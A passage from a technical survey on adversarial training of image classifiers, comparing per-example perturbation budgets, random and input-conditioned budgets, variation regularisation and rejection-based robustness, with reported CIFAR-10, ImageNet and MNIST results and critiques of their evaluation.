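Very large budgets are not useful even when training avoids the collapse. N-FGSM did not collapse at 24/255, but the network had only 40.16 percent clean accuracy and 15.3 percent robust accuracy at that budget.

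## Training with a different budget for each example

Some images lie much closer than others to another class, so several groups have given each training image its own ε. They hypothesize that any single value is too large for some images and too small for others. These budgets depend on the image, unlike budgets drawn at random for the whole data set. If the hypothesis is right, training at one budget should leave some images with almost no margin, and individual budgets should raise clean accuracy without an equal loss of robustness.

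### Margins below and above the training budget

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, proved that adversarial training acts differently on an image depending on whether ε is smaller or larger than the image's margin. Their loss is the network's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right class. It is negative when the network is right and zero at the decision boundary. Let r be the length of the shortest perturbation that raises the loss to some level ρ:

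$$r_\theta(\rho)=\min\{\|\delta\| : L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\ge\rho\}.$$

Since zero loss marks the boundary, r(0) is the margin. Now let ρ be the largest loss anywhere in the ball of radius ε before a training step, and suppose that the step, which changes the weights from θ₀ to θ₁, lowers this largest loss. The theorem says that

$$r_{\theta_1}(\rho)\;\ge\; r_{\theta_0}(\rho).$$

The proof is by contradiction. Before the step, the loss reaches ρ at some perturbation in the ball, so r(ρ) is at most ε. If the step shrank r(ρ), the loss would still reach ρ at a perturbation shorter than ε, which is impossible because the step brought every loss in the ball below ρ.

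If ε is smaller than the margin, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly and ρ is negative. The shortest perturbation that reaches ρ is then no longer than the shortest one that reaches zero, so r(ρ) is a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is zero or more and r(ρ) is an upper bound. When ε equals the margin, r(ρ) does too. Ding and colleagues conclude that training at a fixed ε maximises a lower bound for images with wide margins and an upper bound for images with narrow ones. However, the theorem shows only that a successful step does not reduce the bound, and a real step averages over a batch, so it may not succeed for every image.

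Suppose that, in units of 1/255, the training budget is 8 and three images, called close, middle and distant, have margins of 2, 9 and 14. Suppose also that the largest loss within distance r of each image is r minus its margin.

For the close image, the largest loss in the ball is 8 − 2 = 6. A training step could lower it to 4 by shifting the whole curve down to r − 4, which widens the margin from 2 to 4. The step could also lower it to 4 by flattening the curve to 4(r − 1)/7. This shrinks the margin from 2 to 1, even though the upper bound, the distance at which the loss reaches 6, grows from 8 to 11.5. The training objective has the same value in both cases.

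The middle and distant images start with largest losses of −1 and −6. Any step that lowers these losses keeps the whole ball on the right side of the boundary, so both margins stay above 8. But the distant image was already safe at 8/255, and the objective does little to increase its margin further.

Ding and colleagues looked for this effect by estimating the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch. After training with a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8 percent of the images had margins below 0.05, while some others had margins above 2.5. When each image had its own budget, 20.4 percent had margins below 0.05. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, but 2.5 is about five times the usual L2 budget. At usual budgets, far fewer images may have such narrow margins.

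### Training each image at its margin

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training sets the ε for each image to that image's current margin. Ding and colleagues show that, for a smooth loss, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is a multiple of the gradient of the loss at the nearest misclassified point. Lowering the loss at that point therefore widens the margin. A weaker version of the result covers ReLU networks and the L∞ norm.

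1. Split each batch into images that the network classifies correctly and images that it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, run PGD at the ε stored from the last time that image came up.
3. Search along the line from the image through the PGD result, by repeated halving, for the point where the prediction changes. Store its distance as the image's new ε.
4. Leave out the perturbed image if this distance is not below a threshold, d_max.
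5. Update the weights on the clean versions of the misclassified images and on a mixture of clean and perturbed versions of the others.

With d_max at 12/255, MMA would train the close image at 2/255 and the middle image at 9/255, and would use only the clean version of the distant one. Step 5 includes clean images because, without them, the loss surface became so flat that PGD had trouble finding good perturbations.

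Ding and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 and tested it at eight L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. They attacked it with many PGD runs, including some built against the other networks in the study. The average in the table covers clean accuracy and all eight budgets.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 | 27.27 |
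| Fixed, 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 | 28.28 |
| MMA, d_max 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 1.43 | 26.87 |
| MMA, d_max 20/255 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 16.55 | 3.25 | 28.86 |
| MMA, d_max 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 | 29.39 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 18.23 | 3.57 | 30.46 |

MMA is much less sensitive to d_max than fixed-budget training is to ε. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by four points, whereas doubling the fixed budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by sixteen. At a fixed 24/255, training failed and left about 10 percent accuracy at every test budget. Raising the budget from zero over the first 50 epochs prevented this failure, as the theorem would suggest. Margins are close to zero early in training, so a large ε at that stage only raises upper bounds on them.

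The averages are weaker evidence, because six of the nine values come from budgets above 8/255. Across only clean images and attacks at 4/255 and 8/255, the network trained at a fixed 8/255 averages 66.4 percent accuracy and MMA with the largest d_max averages 65.5 percent. MMA's advantage is its accuracy against large attacks, which is 6.6 points higher at 16/255, while its clean accuracy is almost the same.

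TRADES had the highest average, although it trains at a single budget, and MMA did better only at budgets of 16/255 and above. The TRADES network was one its developers had released, so some of its lead may come from a different architecture or training schedule. Still, a method evidently doesn't need a separate budget for each example to do well across a range of attacks.

The results in *MMA Training* are even closer for L2 attacks. A network trained at a fixed budget of 1.5 averaged 41.75 percent accuracy over clean images and budgets from 0.5 to 2.5. Two MMA runs with d_max set to 3.0 averaged 41.59 and 41.16 percent. The MMA runs were about six points more accurate on clean images but less accurate at every test budget from 1.0 upwards.

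All of these figures come from PGD. Ding and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and it found nothing that PGD had missed. But when Croce and Hein tested the network with d_max at 32/255 using AutoAttack, its accuracy at 8/255 was about 41 percent, six points below the published figure. The fixed-budget networks in the table might have lost accuracy too, but MMA's lead over them at 8/255 was less than two points under PGD.

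### Raising and lowering each budget between epochs

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argued that the conflict between labels that Addepalli's group later described at 16/255 can arise even at 8/255. They show a CIFAR-10 bird whose ball of that radius contains an image that looks like a deer. (How often real photographs of different classes lie that close together is a separate question, which one can answer by measuring distances in the data set.)

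Their method stores an ε for each training image and adjusts it once per epoch, using a step γ of 1.9/255 on CIFAR-10. It first attacks the image at ε + γ. If the network classifies the attacked image correctly, the target is ε + γ. Otherwise, the method attacks at ε, and the target is ε if the network classifies that image correctly and ε − γ if it does not. The stored ε then moves a tenth of the way to the target, so it changes by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. Training starts with a warm-up of five or ten epochs at a uniform 8/255, because a network early in training misclassifies almost every attacked image, which would shrink all the budgets at once.

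In the example with three images, the close image's budget falls from 8 to 7.81 in the epoch after the warm-up. If its margin stayed at 2, its budget would take 32 epochs to drop below 2. The middle image keeps its budget of 8. The distant image's budget rises to 8.19, then levels off at about 12.2, because an attack at ε + γ would succeed beyond that point.

Balaji and colleagues report that the average ε over the CIFAR-10 training images settled near 11/255. They don't explain why, but the update rule suggests some reasons. After the warm-up, the rule does not use 8/255. Each ε follows the margin of a training image, and a network can build wide margins around images it has seen many times. Some budgets rose far above 8/255 while none can fall below zero, which pulls the average up. The ten-step attack may also miss the nearest misclassified point, which would make the margin seem larger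 than it is.

The table compares networks trained this way with networks trained at a fixed 8/255. "Attacked" is accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Data and network | Fixed: clean | Attacked | Adaptive: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 42.36 | 87.26 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85 | 44.84 | 91.34 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 19.91 | 63.90 | 17.11 |
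| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58 | 25.49 | 68.80 | 24.36 |

Clean accuracy rose by four to nine points. Accuracy under attack fell by one to three points in three cases and rose in the fourth. (The paper lists that network's clean accuracy as 91.34 percent in one table and 90.67 percent in two others.) The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also gained five points on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

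When every image gets the same budget, a larger budget lowers clean accuracy. Here a larger average budget came with higher clean accuracy, so how the budget is divided among images seems to matter, as the hypothesis predicts. But the method also trains on the clean version of any image the network misclassifies, as MMA does. That alone could raise clean accuracy, and the published ablation doesn't isolate its effect because it varies only the warm-up.

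The measured benefit of adaptive budgets also depends on the baseline. Balaji and colleagues trained fixed-budget networks at every whole-number budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and their adaptive networks did better than the resulting trade-off curve. But they describe no early stopping, and Sridhar's early-stopped ResNet-18 networks come close to the adaptive one. Interpolating linearly between Sridhar's networks trained at 4/255 and 6/255 gives about 40 percent robust accuracy at 87.26 percent clean accuracy, the level at which the adaptive network's robust accuracy was 41.16 percent. Sridhar's group used a weaker attack, so the true gap is probably somewhat wider than one point.

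On ImageNet, the fixed budget was 16/255, and the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 16/255 | 50.99 | 50.89 | 49.11 | 44.71 | 35.82 |
| Adaptive | 62.71 | 61.52 | 54.63 | 39.90 | 22.72 |

The adaptive network's accuracy is nearly twelve points higher on clean images and thirteen points lower at 16/255. Training with a smaller fixed budget might have produced much the same trade-off, but the ImageNet comparison does not include a network trained that way.

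Balaji and colleagues also show images that received very small or very large budgets. Those with small budgets tend to look ambiguous, and a perturbation of 16/255 visibly turns them into another class, while those with large budgets hardly change. This fits the hypothesis, but the method measures the distance to the network's own decision boundary, not to another class, so a clear image can also get a small ε if the network has not learned it well.

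### Softer labels at larger budgets

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) begins with a toy example in which a straight line can separate two classes of points with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training at a budget of 1 found nearly the right line. At a budget of 4 the line was badly wrong, because no separating line stays 4 units away from every point and training sacrificed some points to protect others. The example shows that a budget can be too large for a whole data set, but a smaller fixed budget would solve that problem just as well as individual budgets would.

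They also trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 at three fixed budgets and attacked them all at 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

| Training budget | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on training images | 99.96 | 99.99 | 99.16 |
| Robust accuracy on test images | 69.79 | 69.06 | 66.04 |

The loss of almost four points on test images is close to what Hou and Liu found between training at 2/255 and at 8/255. But the network trained at 0.03 still classified 99 percent of its training images correctly, so it had learned the difficult ones too, at least against small attacks. At this budget, the harm is to accuracy on new images. The neglected training images that Ding's group counted came from training at a much larger budget.

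CAT, short for customized adversarial training, starts each image's ε at zero. Each time an image comes up, CAT attacks it at ε + 0.005 and keeps the larger budget if the attack fails, up to a cap of 8/255. If the attack succeeds, ε stays the same. The close image would stop at 0.005, or about 1.3/255, and the other two would both reach the cap. CAT therefore addresses only half of the hypothesis, namely that 8/255 is too large for some images.

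Cheng and colleagues added a second idea. An image that an attack has pushed to the decision boundary should not carry a fully confident label, so CAT softens the label in proportion to ε:

$$\tilde{y}_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u,$$

where u is a random set of class probabilities and c is 10. At the cap, cε is about 0.31, so 69 percent of the label stays on the true class and CAT spreads the rest at random over all ten classes. At the close image's budget, it spreads only 5 percent. Addepalli's mixed targets serve a similar purpose, but they favour the class that the image has come to resemble.

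A generalisation bound gives some reason to widen the narrowest margins first. For a network with no training errors, the bound on test error grows with the average of 1/m over the training images, where m combines the distance to the boundary with the confidence of the output. If m were the margin alone, the average for the three images would be 0.23. Doubling the close image's margin would cut it to 0.14, and doubling the distant image's margin only to 0.22.

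CAT's reported accuracies are far higher than those of MMA or Balaji's method. A WideResNet trained with CAT had 93.48 percent clean accuracy and 73.38 percent under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy was only 61.88 percent under the C&W attack, which maximises the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy. This difference of more than eleven points suggests that PGD was failing for reasons other than robustness. Random soft labels could well make the cross-entropy gradient less useful to an attacker. Cheng and colleagues then added a C&W term to the training loss, and accuracy under C&W rose to 71.67 percent, but this network had trained against the same loss that the attack uses.

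These figures need checking with stronger attacks, because Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 reached less than 59 percent at the same budget even with half a million extra training images. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Balaji and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, so their robust accuracies may be several points too high, as MMA's was.

In CAT's own ablation on VGG-16, individual budgets and soft labels each did little to raise robust accuracy when used alone, and only the combination produced the large improvement. If part of that improvement comes from PGD failing to find adversarial examples, the budgets contribute even less.

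### Finding the budget during the attack

A search for the right ε can also happen inside the attack, with nothing stored between epochs. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed this to address the "robustness cliff", the kind of drop seen in Mądry's MNIST curve. Their attacks move brightness from pixel to pixel, and the budget limits the amount moved multiplied by the distance. A budget of 0.1 lets an attacker shift a tenth of an image's brightness by one pixel.

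On CIFAR-10, the training attack starts at a budget of 0.01 and multiplies it by 1.5 after every five PGD steps. It stops at the first success or after 50 steps, when the budget has reached 0.38. In an L∞ version that started at 1/255, the training budget would be 2.25/255 for the close image, 11.4/255 for the middle one and 17.1/255 for the distant one. Each budget would exceed the image's margin by up to 50%, and above the margin the theorem guarantees only an upper bound.

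The resulting ResNet-18 had 76 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.1, compared with 3 percent after ordinary training, but its clean accuracy fell from 94.7 to 80.7 percent. The experiment shows that adversarial training works against these attacks. It does not show that the search prevents a sudden drop in accuracy, because Wong and colleagues did not train a network at a fixed budget of the same kind for comparison.

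Single-step training is meant to save computation, so extra attacks on every image are a particular drawback there. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) avoids them by ranking training images by the network's confidence and setting each image's budget from its rank, instead of giving every image 8/255. It also softens the labels, using the network's current accuracy on the batch. Ranking adds almost no computation, but a rank is a cruder guide than a measured margin, because a network can be very confident about an image close to its decision boundary.

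## Training one model for a range of budgets

Drawing ε at random during training takes less work than estimating a margin for every image. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) recommended it after finding that ImageNet networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16/255 for each attacked image, with smaller values more likely.

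Real robustness at one budget extends to all smaller ones, so their finding probably reflects the single-step attacks they trained with. The finding looks like the weakness that Teymourian's group later called epsilon overfitting. Training with random budgets kept accuracy between 73.5 and 74.5 percent against single-step attacks from 2/255 to 16/255. But a multi-step attack cut it to 29.1 percent at 2/255 and 1.5 percent at 16/255, little better than after ordinary training.

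### Random budgets with a multi-step attack

Hou and Liu trained with PGD, drawing ε uniformly at random instead of fixing it at 8/255. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 84.07 to 87.59 percent and lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 43.10 to 39.21 percent.

The training objective is now the worst-case loss averaged over budgets. This is closely related to the expected robustness that Ngnawé's group used as a score, with loss in place of accuracy. The network has no information about which budget applies, so one set of weights has to be a compromise among them all. The resulting model performs much like one trained at a fixed 4/255, with 0.9 points less clean accuracy and 2.6 points more accuracy under attacks of 8/255. Averaged over clean images and attacks of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, accuracy is 71.23 percent with random budgets and 70.62 percent with a fixed 4/255.

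Accuracy suffers most at the largest budget, probably because few training attacks come near that size. In another of Hou and Liu's experiments, a model trained with budgets sampled uniformly from 0 to 0.3 had 3.6 percent accuracy at 0.3, compared with 12.2 percent for a model trained only at 0.3.

### A network that takes the budget as an input

Hou and Liu's main proposal, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), avoids part of this compromise by giving the network ε as a second input. All budgets share most of the weights, and a small added module adjusts the network's internal features to ε. Training on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 works as follows.

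1. Draw a budget for the image. It is zero with probability 3/7, and 1, 2, 4 or 8/255 with probability 1/7 each.
2. Turn ε into a list of sines and cosines, sin(2πωε) and cos(2πωε), for many random frequencies ω. At ω = 4, for example, a budget of 4/255 becomes (0.38, 0.92) and 8/255 becomes (0.71, 0.71).
3. Feed this list to a small network that outputs two numbers for each channel (one of the feature maps in a layer): a scaling Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε).
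4. Replace each channel h with (1 + Γ(ε))h + B(ε).
5. Run PGD at budget ε against the network with that same ε as its input, and update all the weights on the result.

The sines and cosines spread nearby budgets apart while still letting the network interpolate between them. Hou and Liu found that this worked better than entering ε as a plain number or learning a separate code for each budget. The full objective is

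$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta;\,\varepsilon),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where P is the distribution in step 1. The budget appears twice, as the size of the ball and as an input to the network. Without the second appearance, this would be ordinary random-budget training.

The module adds 4.6 percent to the number of parameters, and its adjustments are small. As ε rises from 0 to 8/255, the average factor by which it scales the network's features falls by between 0.005 and 0.036 in each of the sixteen layers that Hou and Liu list.

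### Knowing the budget and not knowing it

Hou and Liu tested the network with its budget input set to the true test budget and with that input fixed at 8/255. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. Each figure in the last row comes from a separate network trained at that test budget.

| ResNet-18 | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training at 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.79 |
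| Uniform random budget | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 | 71.23 |
| TCN, input fixed at 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 | 73.14 |
| TCN, input at true budget | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 | 74.66 |
| Five specialised networks | 95.09 | 86.80 | 79.28 | 65.51 | 43.10 | 73.96 |

With its input fixed at 8/255, the TCN can be run without information about the attack, so the comparison with fixed training is fair. The TCN leads by two to four points at every budget, though part of that lead may come from robust overfitting in the fixed-budget network. Sridhar's early-stopped ResNet-18, also trained at 8/255, reached 48.77 percent at that budget. This was higher than the TCN's result, but the ResNet's clean accuracy was nearly three points lower.

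Setting the input to the true budget raises the average by only another 1.5 points. The gain is 6.4 points on clean images and 3.7 at 1/255, but at 4/255 the true budget scores 3.4 points lower than an input of 8/255. Hou and Liu also tested budgets not used in training, setting the input to the next larger training budget. At 5/255 the network scored 64.04 percent, four points higher than the best fixed-budget network.

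The true-budget row assumes that the defender knows whether an image has been attacked and how large the attack is, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. If the defender sets the ε input to zero and the attack is 8/255, accuracy is 11.68 percent. The model needs different ε inputs to reach 93.85 percent on clean images and 45.16 percent at 8/255, so a defender cannot get both without a reliable way to estimate ε. Hou and Liu leave that estimate to future work. An attacker could also target the estimator with perturbations that make a large attack look like a small one.

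Combining separate networks does not solve the problem. An ensemble with five times as many parameters averaged 65.14 percent accuracy but reached only 20.13 percent at 8/255.

### The claim to match specialised networks

Hou and Liu say that one TCN matches or surpasses a full set of networks trained at separate budgets. This roughly holds on CIFAR-10 under PGD, apart from a small loss on clean images, but not on Tiny-ImageNet. There, with the wide network and the true budget as input, the TCN scores 21.82 percent at 8/255, while the specialised network scores 39.61 percent. With ResNet-18, the TCN scores below the specialised network at all five budgets. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 also beats it at four of the five, even though it receives no information about the attack.

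The CIFAR-100 results are also inconsistent. The main result for ResNet-18 at 4/255 is 38.86 percent, but the four runs in which Hou and Liu varied the share of clean images all scored between 34.2 and 34.5 percent at that budget.

Stronger attacks weaken the claim on CIFAR-10 too. These are the results at 8/255:

| Architecture | Specialised, PGD-20 | TCN, PGD-20 | Specialised, AutoAttack | TCN, AutoAttack |
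|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 43.10 | 45.16 | 31.29 | 25.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 45.09 | 46.63 | 37.51 | 24.47 |

The wide TCN's accuracy drops 22 points when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack, while the specialised network's drops less than eight, so PGD was probably a poor test of the TCN. Hou and Liu write that the TCN matches or beats the best fixed-budget network at every budget under all three of their attacks, but in their own AutoAttack results it does worse at 2, 4 and 8/255 for both architectures. The wide TCN averages 66.8 percent under AutoAttack across the five test budgets when given the true budget as input. A plain WideResNet trained at 4/255 averages 69.9 percent and doesn't need to know the budget.

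The TCN did no better on news articles, where it averaged 50.8 percent over the six word-replacement budgets, against 51.3 percent for an ordinary classifier trained at the largest budget. Nobody outside the group appears to have published a re-test, so the evidence for the TCN is limited to these mixed results.

### Conditioning on the weight of the robust loss

An earlier method also puts a control on the trained network, but the control sets how much robustness matters and not how large the attack is. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, kept ε at 8/255 and varied the weight λ in

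$$(1-\lambda)\,L(f(x;\lambda),\,y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta;\lambda),\,y).$$

Training is ordinary at λ = 0 and adversarial at λ = 1. Each training image gets a λ drawn from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and the network receives it through the same kind of channel-wise scaling and shift that Hou and Liu later used. The user chooses λ after training.

The first version failed. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, changing λ from 1 to 0.1 moved robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, and clean accuracy stayed below 94 percent. The network had fitted the attacked images, and its output depended little on λ.

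Wang and colleagues traced this to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel using its average and spread over recent images. They trained separate networks at different values of λ and compared these statistics. The statistics were similar for all positive values of λ, but those at λ = 0 were very different, even from those at λ = 0.1. Clean and attacked images evidently needed different rescaling, so they kept one set of statistics for λ = 0 and another for every other value.

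With that change, a single SVHN network could be adjusted from 94.43 percent clean and 62.16 percent robust accuracy to 97.07 percent clean and 37.32 percent robust. On three datasets, single networks trained this way came close to the trade-off curve of networks trained separately at each λ, and sometimes did better. They worked as well at values of λ left out of training, such as 0.15 and 0.7, as at the values used in training.

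The user of this network doesn't need to know the size of an attack, only how to weigh mistakes on clean images against mistakes on attacked ones. But the published curves measure robustness only at 8/255, so they don't show how this setting affects robustness to smaller or larger attacks. The attacks were FGSM and multi-step gradient methods, and the gap between the TCN's PGD and AutoAttack results is a reason to test this network with a stronger attack too.

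### Limiting how much the output varies

The TCN was trained on budgets up to the largest one in its main tests. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked what training at one budget can guarantee at a larger one that the defender did not anticipate. They call the training threat model the source, S, and the attacker's threat model the target, T. An attack is unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. For example, the ball of radius 12/255 contains the ball of radius 8/255.

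Let L_S and L_T be the expected worst-case losses under the two threat models, and let L̂_S be the source loss measured on the training set. The gap between what the defender measures and what the attacker can cause has two parts:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big].$$

The right-hand bracket is the usual gap between training and test data. The other one comes from the larger budget, and earlier theory had not bounded it. To do so, Dai and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g, and defined the variation of h over a threat model N as

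$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2 .$$

This is the furthest apart that two permitted versions of the same input can land in feature space, averaged over inputs. Their theorem says that

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and σ how fast that output can change with the features. The reasoning is short. The worst source perturbation and the worst target perturbation both lie in T, so their features differ by at most the variation, and the losses can then differ by at most ρσ times as much.

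The defender can't measure variation over an unknown T, so the argument has to bound it using the variation over S. Dai and colleagues do this with what they call an expansion function, an increasing function s with s(0) = 0 for which V(h,T) is at most s(V(h,S)). Such a function exists for linear features. For example, raising an L∞ budget from 8/255 to 12/255 multiplies their variation by exactly 1.5, if one ignores the limits on pixel values. If the source allows no perturbation, no such function exists in general, because the variation over S is then always zero, however much the features vary over T.

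For deep networks, the evidence for a link is empirical. Dai and colleagues measured variation at 8/255 and 16/255 in 315 saved versions of 15 ResNet-18 networks, and all the points lay below a straight line of modest slope. This result covers only the networks they trained, so another network could have low variation at 8/255 and high variation at 16/255. Dai and colleagues also warn that the bound can be loose.

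The training method follows from the theorem. It adds the variation over the source to the adversarial loss:

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

PGD finds x′ and x″ together by increasing the distance between their features. In the main experiments, h is the whole network, so the penalty applies to the class scores. Training must also include the adversarial loss, because a network with constant output has no variation and no gap between budgets but is useless as a classifier.

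In the table, all accuracies except clean accuracy come from AutoAttack. The L∞ networks were trained at 8/255 and tested at a larger budget of 12/255. The L2 networks were trained at 0.5 and tested at 1.

| Data and network | Norm | λ | Clean | Training budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 |
| | | 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | L∞ | 0 | 85.93 | 49.86 | 28.73 |
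| | | 0.7 | 72.73 | 49.94 | 35.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 0 | 54.94 | 22.74 | 12.61 |
| | | 0.2 | 48.97 | 25.04 | 16.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L2 | 0 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 34.72 |
| | | 1 | 85.21 | 67.38 | 40.74 |

Variation regularisation raised accuracy at the larger budget by four to six points and did not lower it at the training budget. Clean accuracy fell by ten points for ResNet-18 and thirteen for the wide network with L∞, and by about three points with L2.

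Dai and colleagues did not compare this with training at 12/255, because they assume the defender has already chosen 8/255. N-FGSM, the single-step method from de Jorge's group, allows a rough comparison. A ResNet-18 trained with it at 12/255 had 71.03 percent clean accuracy and 30.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, both a little below the regularised network's figures. Multi-step training at 12/255 would be a stronger baseline.

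### Rejecting inputs instead of classifying them

Large perturbations may be easier to reject than to classify. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training overfits to its budget because it trains the network to predict confidently everywhere in the ball. That confidence can't be extended sensibly past the ball's edge, where larger perturbations reach regions that belong to other classes. Uncertainty is easier to extend, so they train the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows.

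The training attack searches the ball for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. The target for the attacked image is then

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y)+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac1K,\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho},$$

where onehot(y) puts all the probability on the true class, K is the number of classes and ρ is 10. At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35. At half the budget it is 0.001, so the target is already almost uniform. The other half of each batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels, which keeps the network confident on those.

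At test time, the system rejects any input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to keep 99 percent of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. They measured robust error among the inputs that pass, so an attack succeeds only if the system accepts a wrong answer. Every network in the table could reject inputs this way. The figures are robust error in percent; lower is better.

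| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 0.03 | SVHN, 0.06 | CIFAR-10, 0.03 | CIFAR-10, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.7 | 100.0 | 48.3 | 87.1 | 59.9 | 90.3 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 7.4 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 |

The smaller budget in each pair is the training budget. On MNIST, adversarial training shows its usual sharp drop in robustness between 0.3 and 0.4, while confidence-calibrated training loses less than five points. On SVHN, confidence-calibrated training is better at both budgets. On CIFAR-10, it gives no protection at 0.06 and is worse than adversarial training at both budgets, though its clean error without rejection is lower, at 10.1 percent compared with 19.4 percent for adversarial training.

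These networks are also hard to attack well. Stutz and colleagues used seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the worst result for each image. On SVHN, the confidence-calibrated network's error was 23.6 percent under the best single run and 39.1 percent under all the runs together, and a further attack might raise the error again.

### What robust accuracy means when a system can reject

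The usual definition of robust accuracy counts a rejection as an error. Definitions that allow rejection count an input as robust if the system classifies the clean version correctly and never accepts a wrong label for a perturbed version. A system can therefore score well under these definitions while rejecting nearly every perturbed input, even though an attacker could use those rejections to stop a car from reading a traffic sign.

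Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, re-tested confidence-calibrated training on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. The system rejected only 1.82 percent of clean digits and had 75.50 percent robust accuracy with rejection allowed. But for 99.30 percent of the test digits, it rejected some perturbed version within a budget of 0.02. The ordinary definition of robust accuracy counts those rejections as errors, so the system scores below 1 percent at 0.02, a budget at which adversarial training has no difficulty.

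Chen and colleagues propose a measure between the two definitions. It counts a rejection as an error if the perturbation is at most αε, but not if it is between αε and ε. Accepting an input with the wrong label is always an error. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy, and setting it to 0 penalises rejection only on clean inputs. For the MNIST system at ε = 0.4, raising α from 0 to 0.05 lowers the score from 75.50 percent to below 1 percent. Plotting the score against α shows how much of a system's robustness depends on rejecting inputs with small perturbations.

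They also prove that a two-class classifier can gain robustness by rejecting some inputs. If a classifier is robust at 4/255 on an image, a system that rejects every input within 4/255 of the classifier's decision boundary still accepts the clean image. The system is also robust on that image at 8/255, provided that rejecting a perturbed input does not count as an error. If it accepted a perturbed image up to 8/255 away and gave it the wrong label, the midpoint between the two images would be within 4/255 of both and would need to have both labels, which is impossible.

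In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a robust detector at ε can be turned into a similarly robust classifier at ε/2. To classify an input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for a point that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. This search is far too slow to run, but the result can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than any known.

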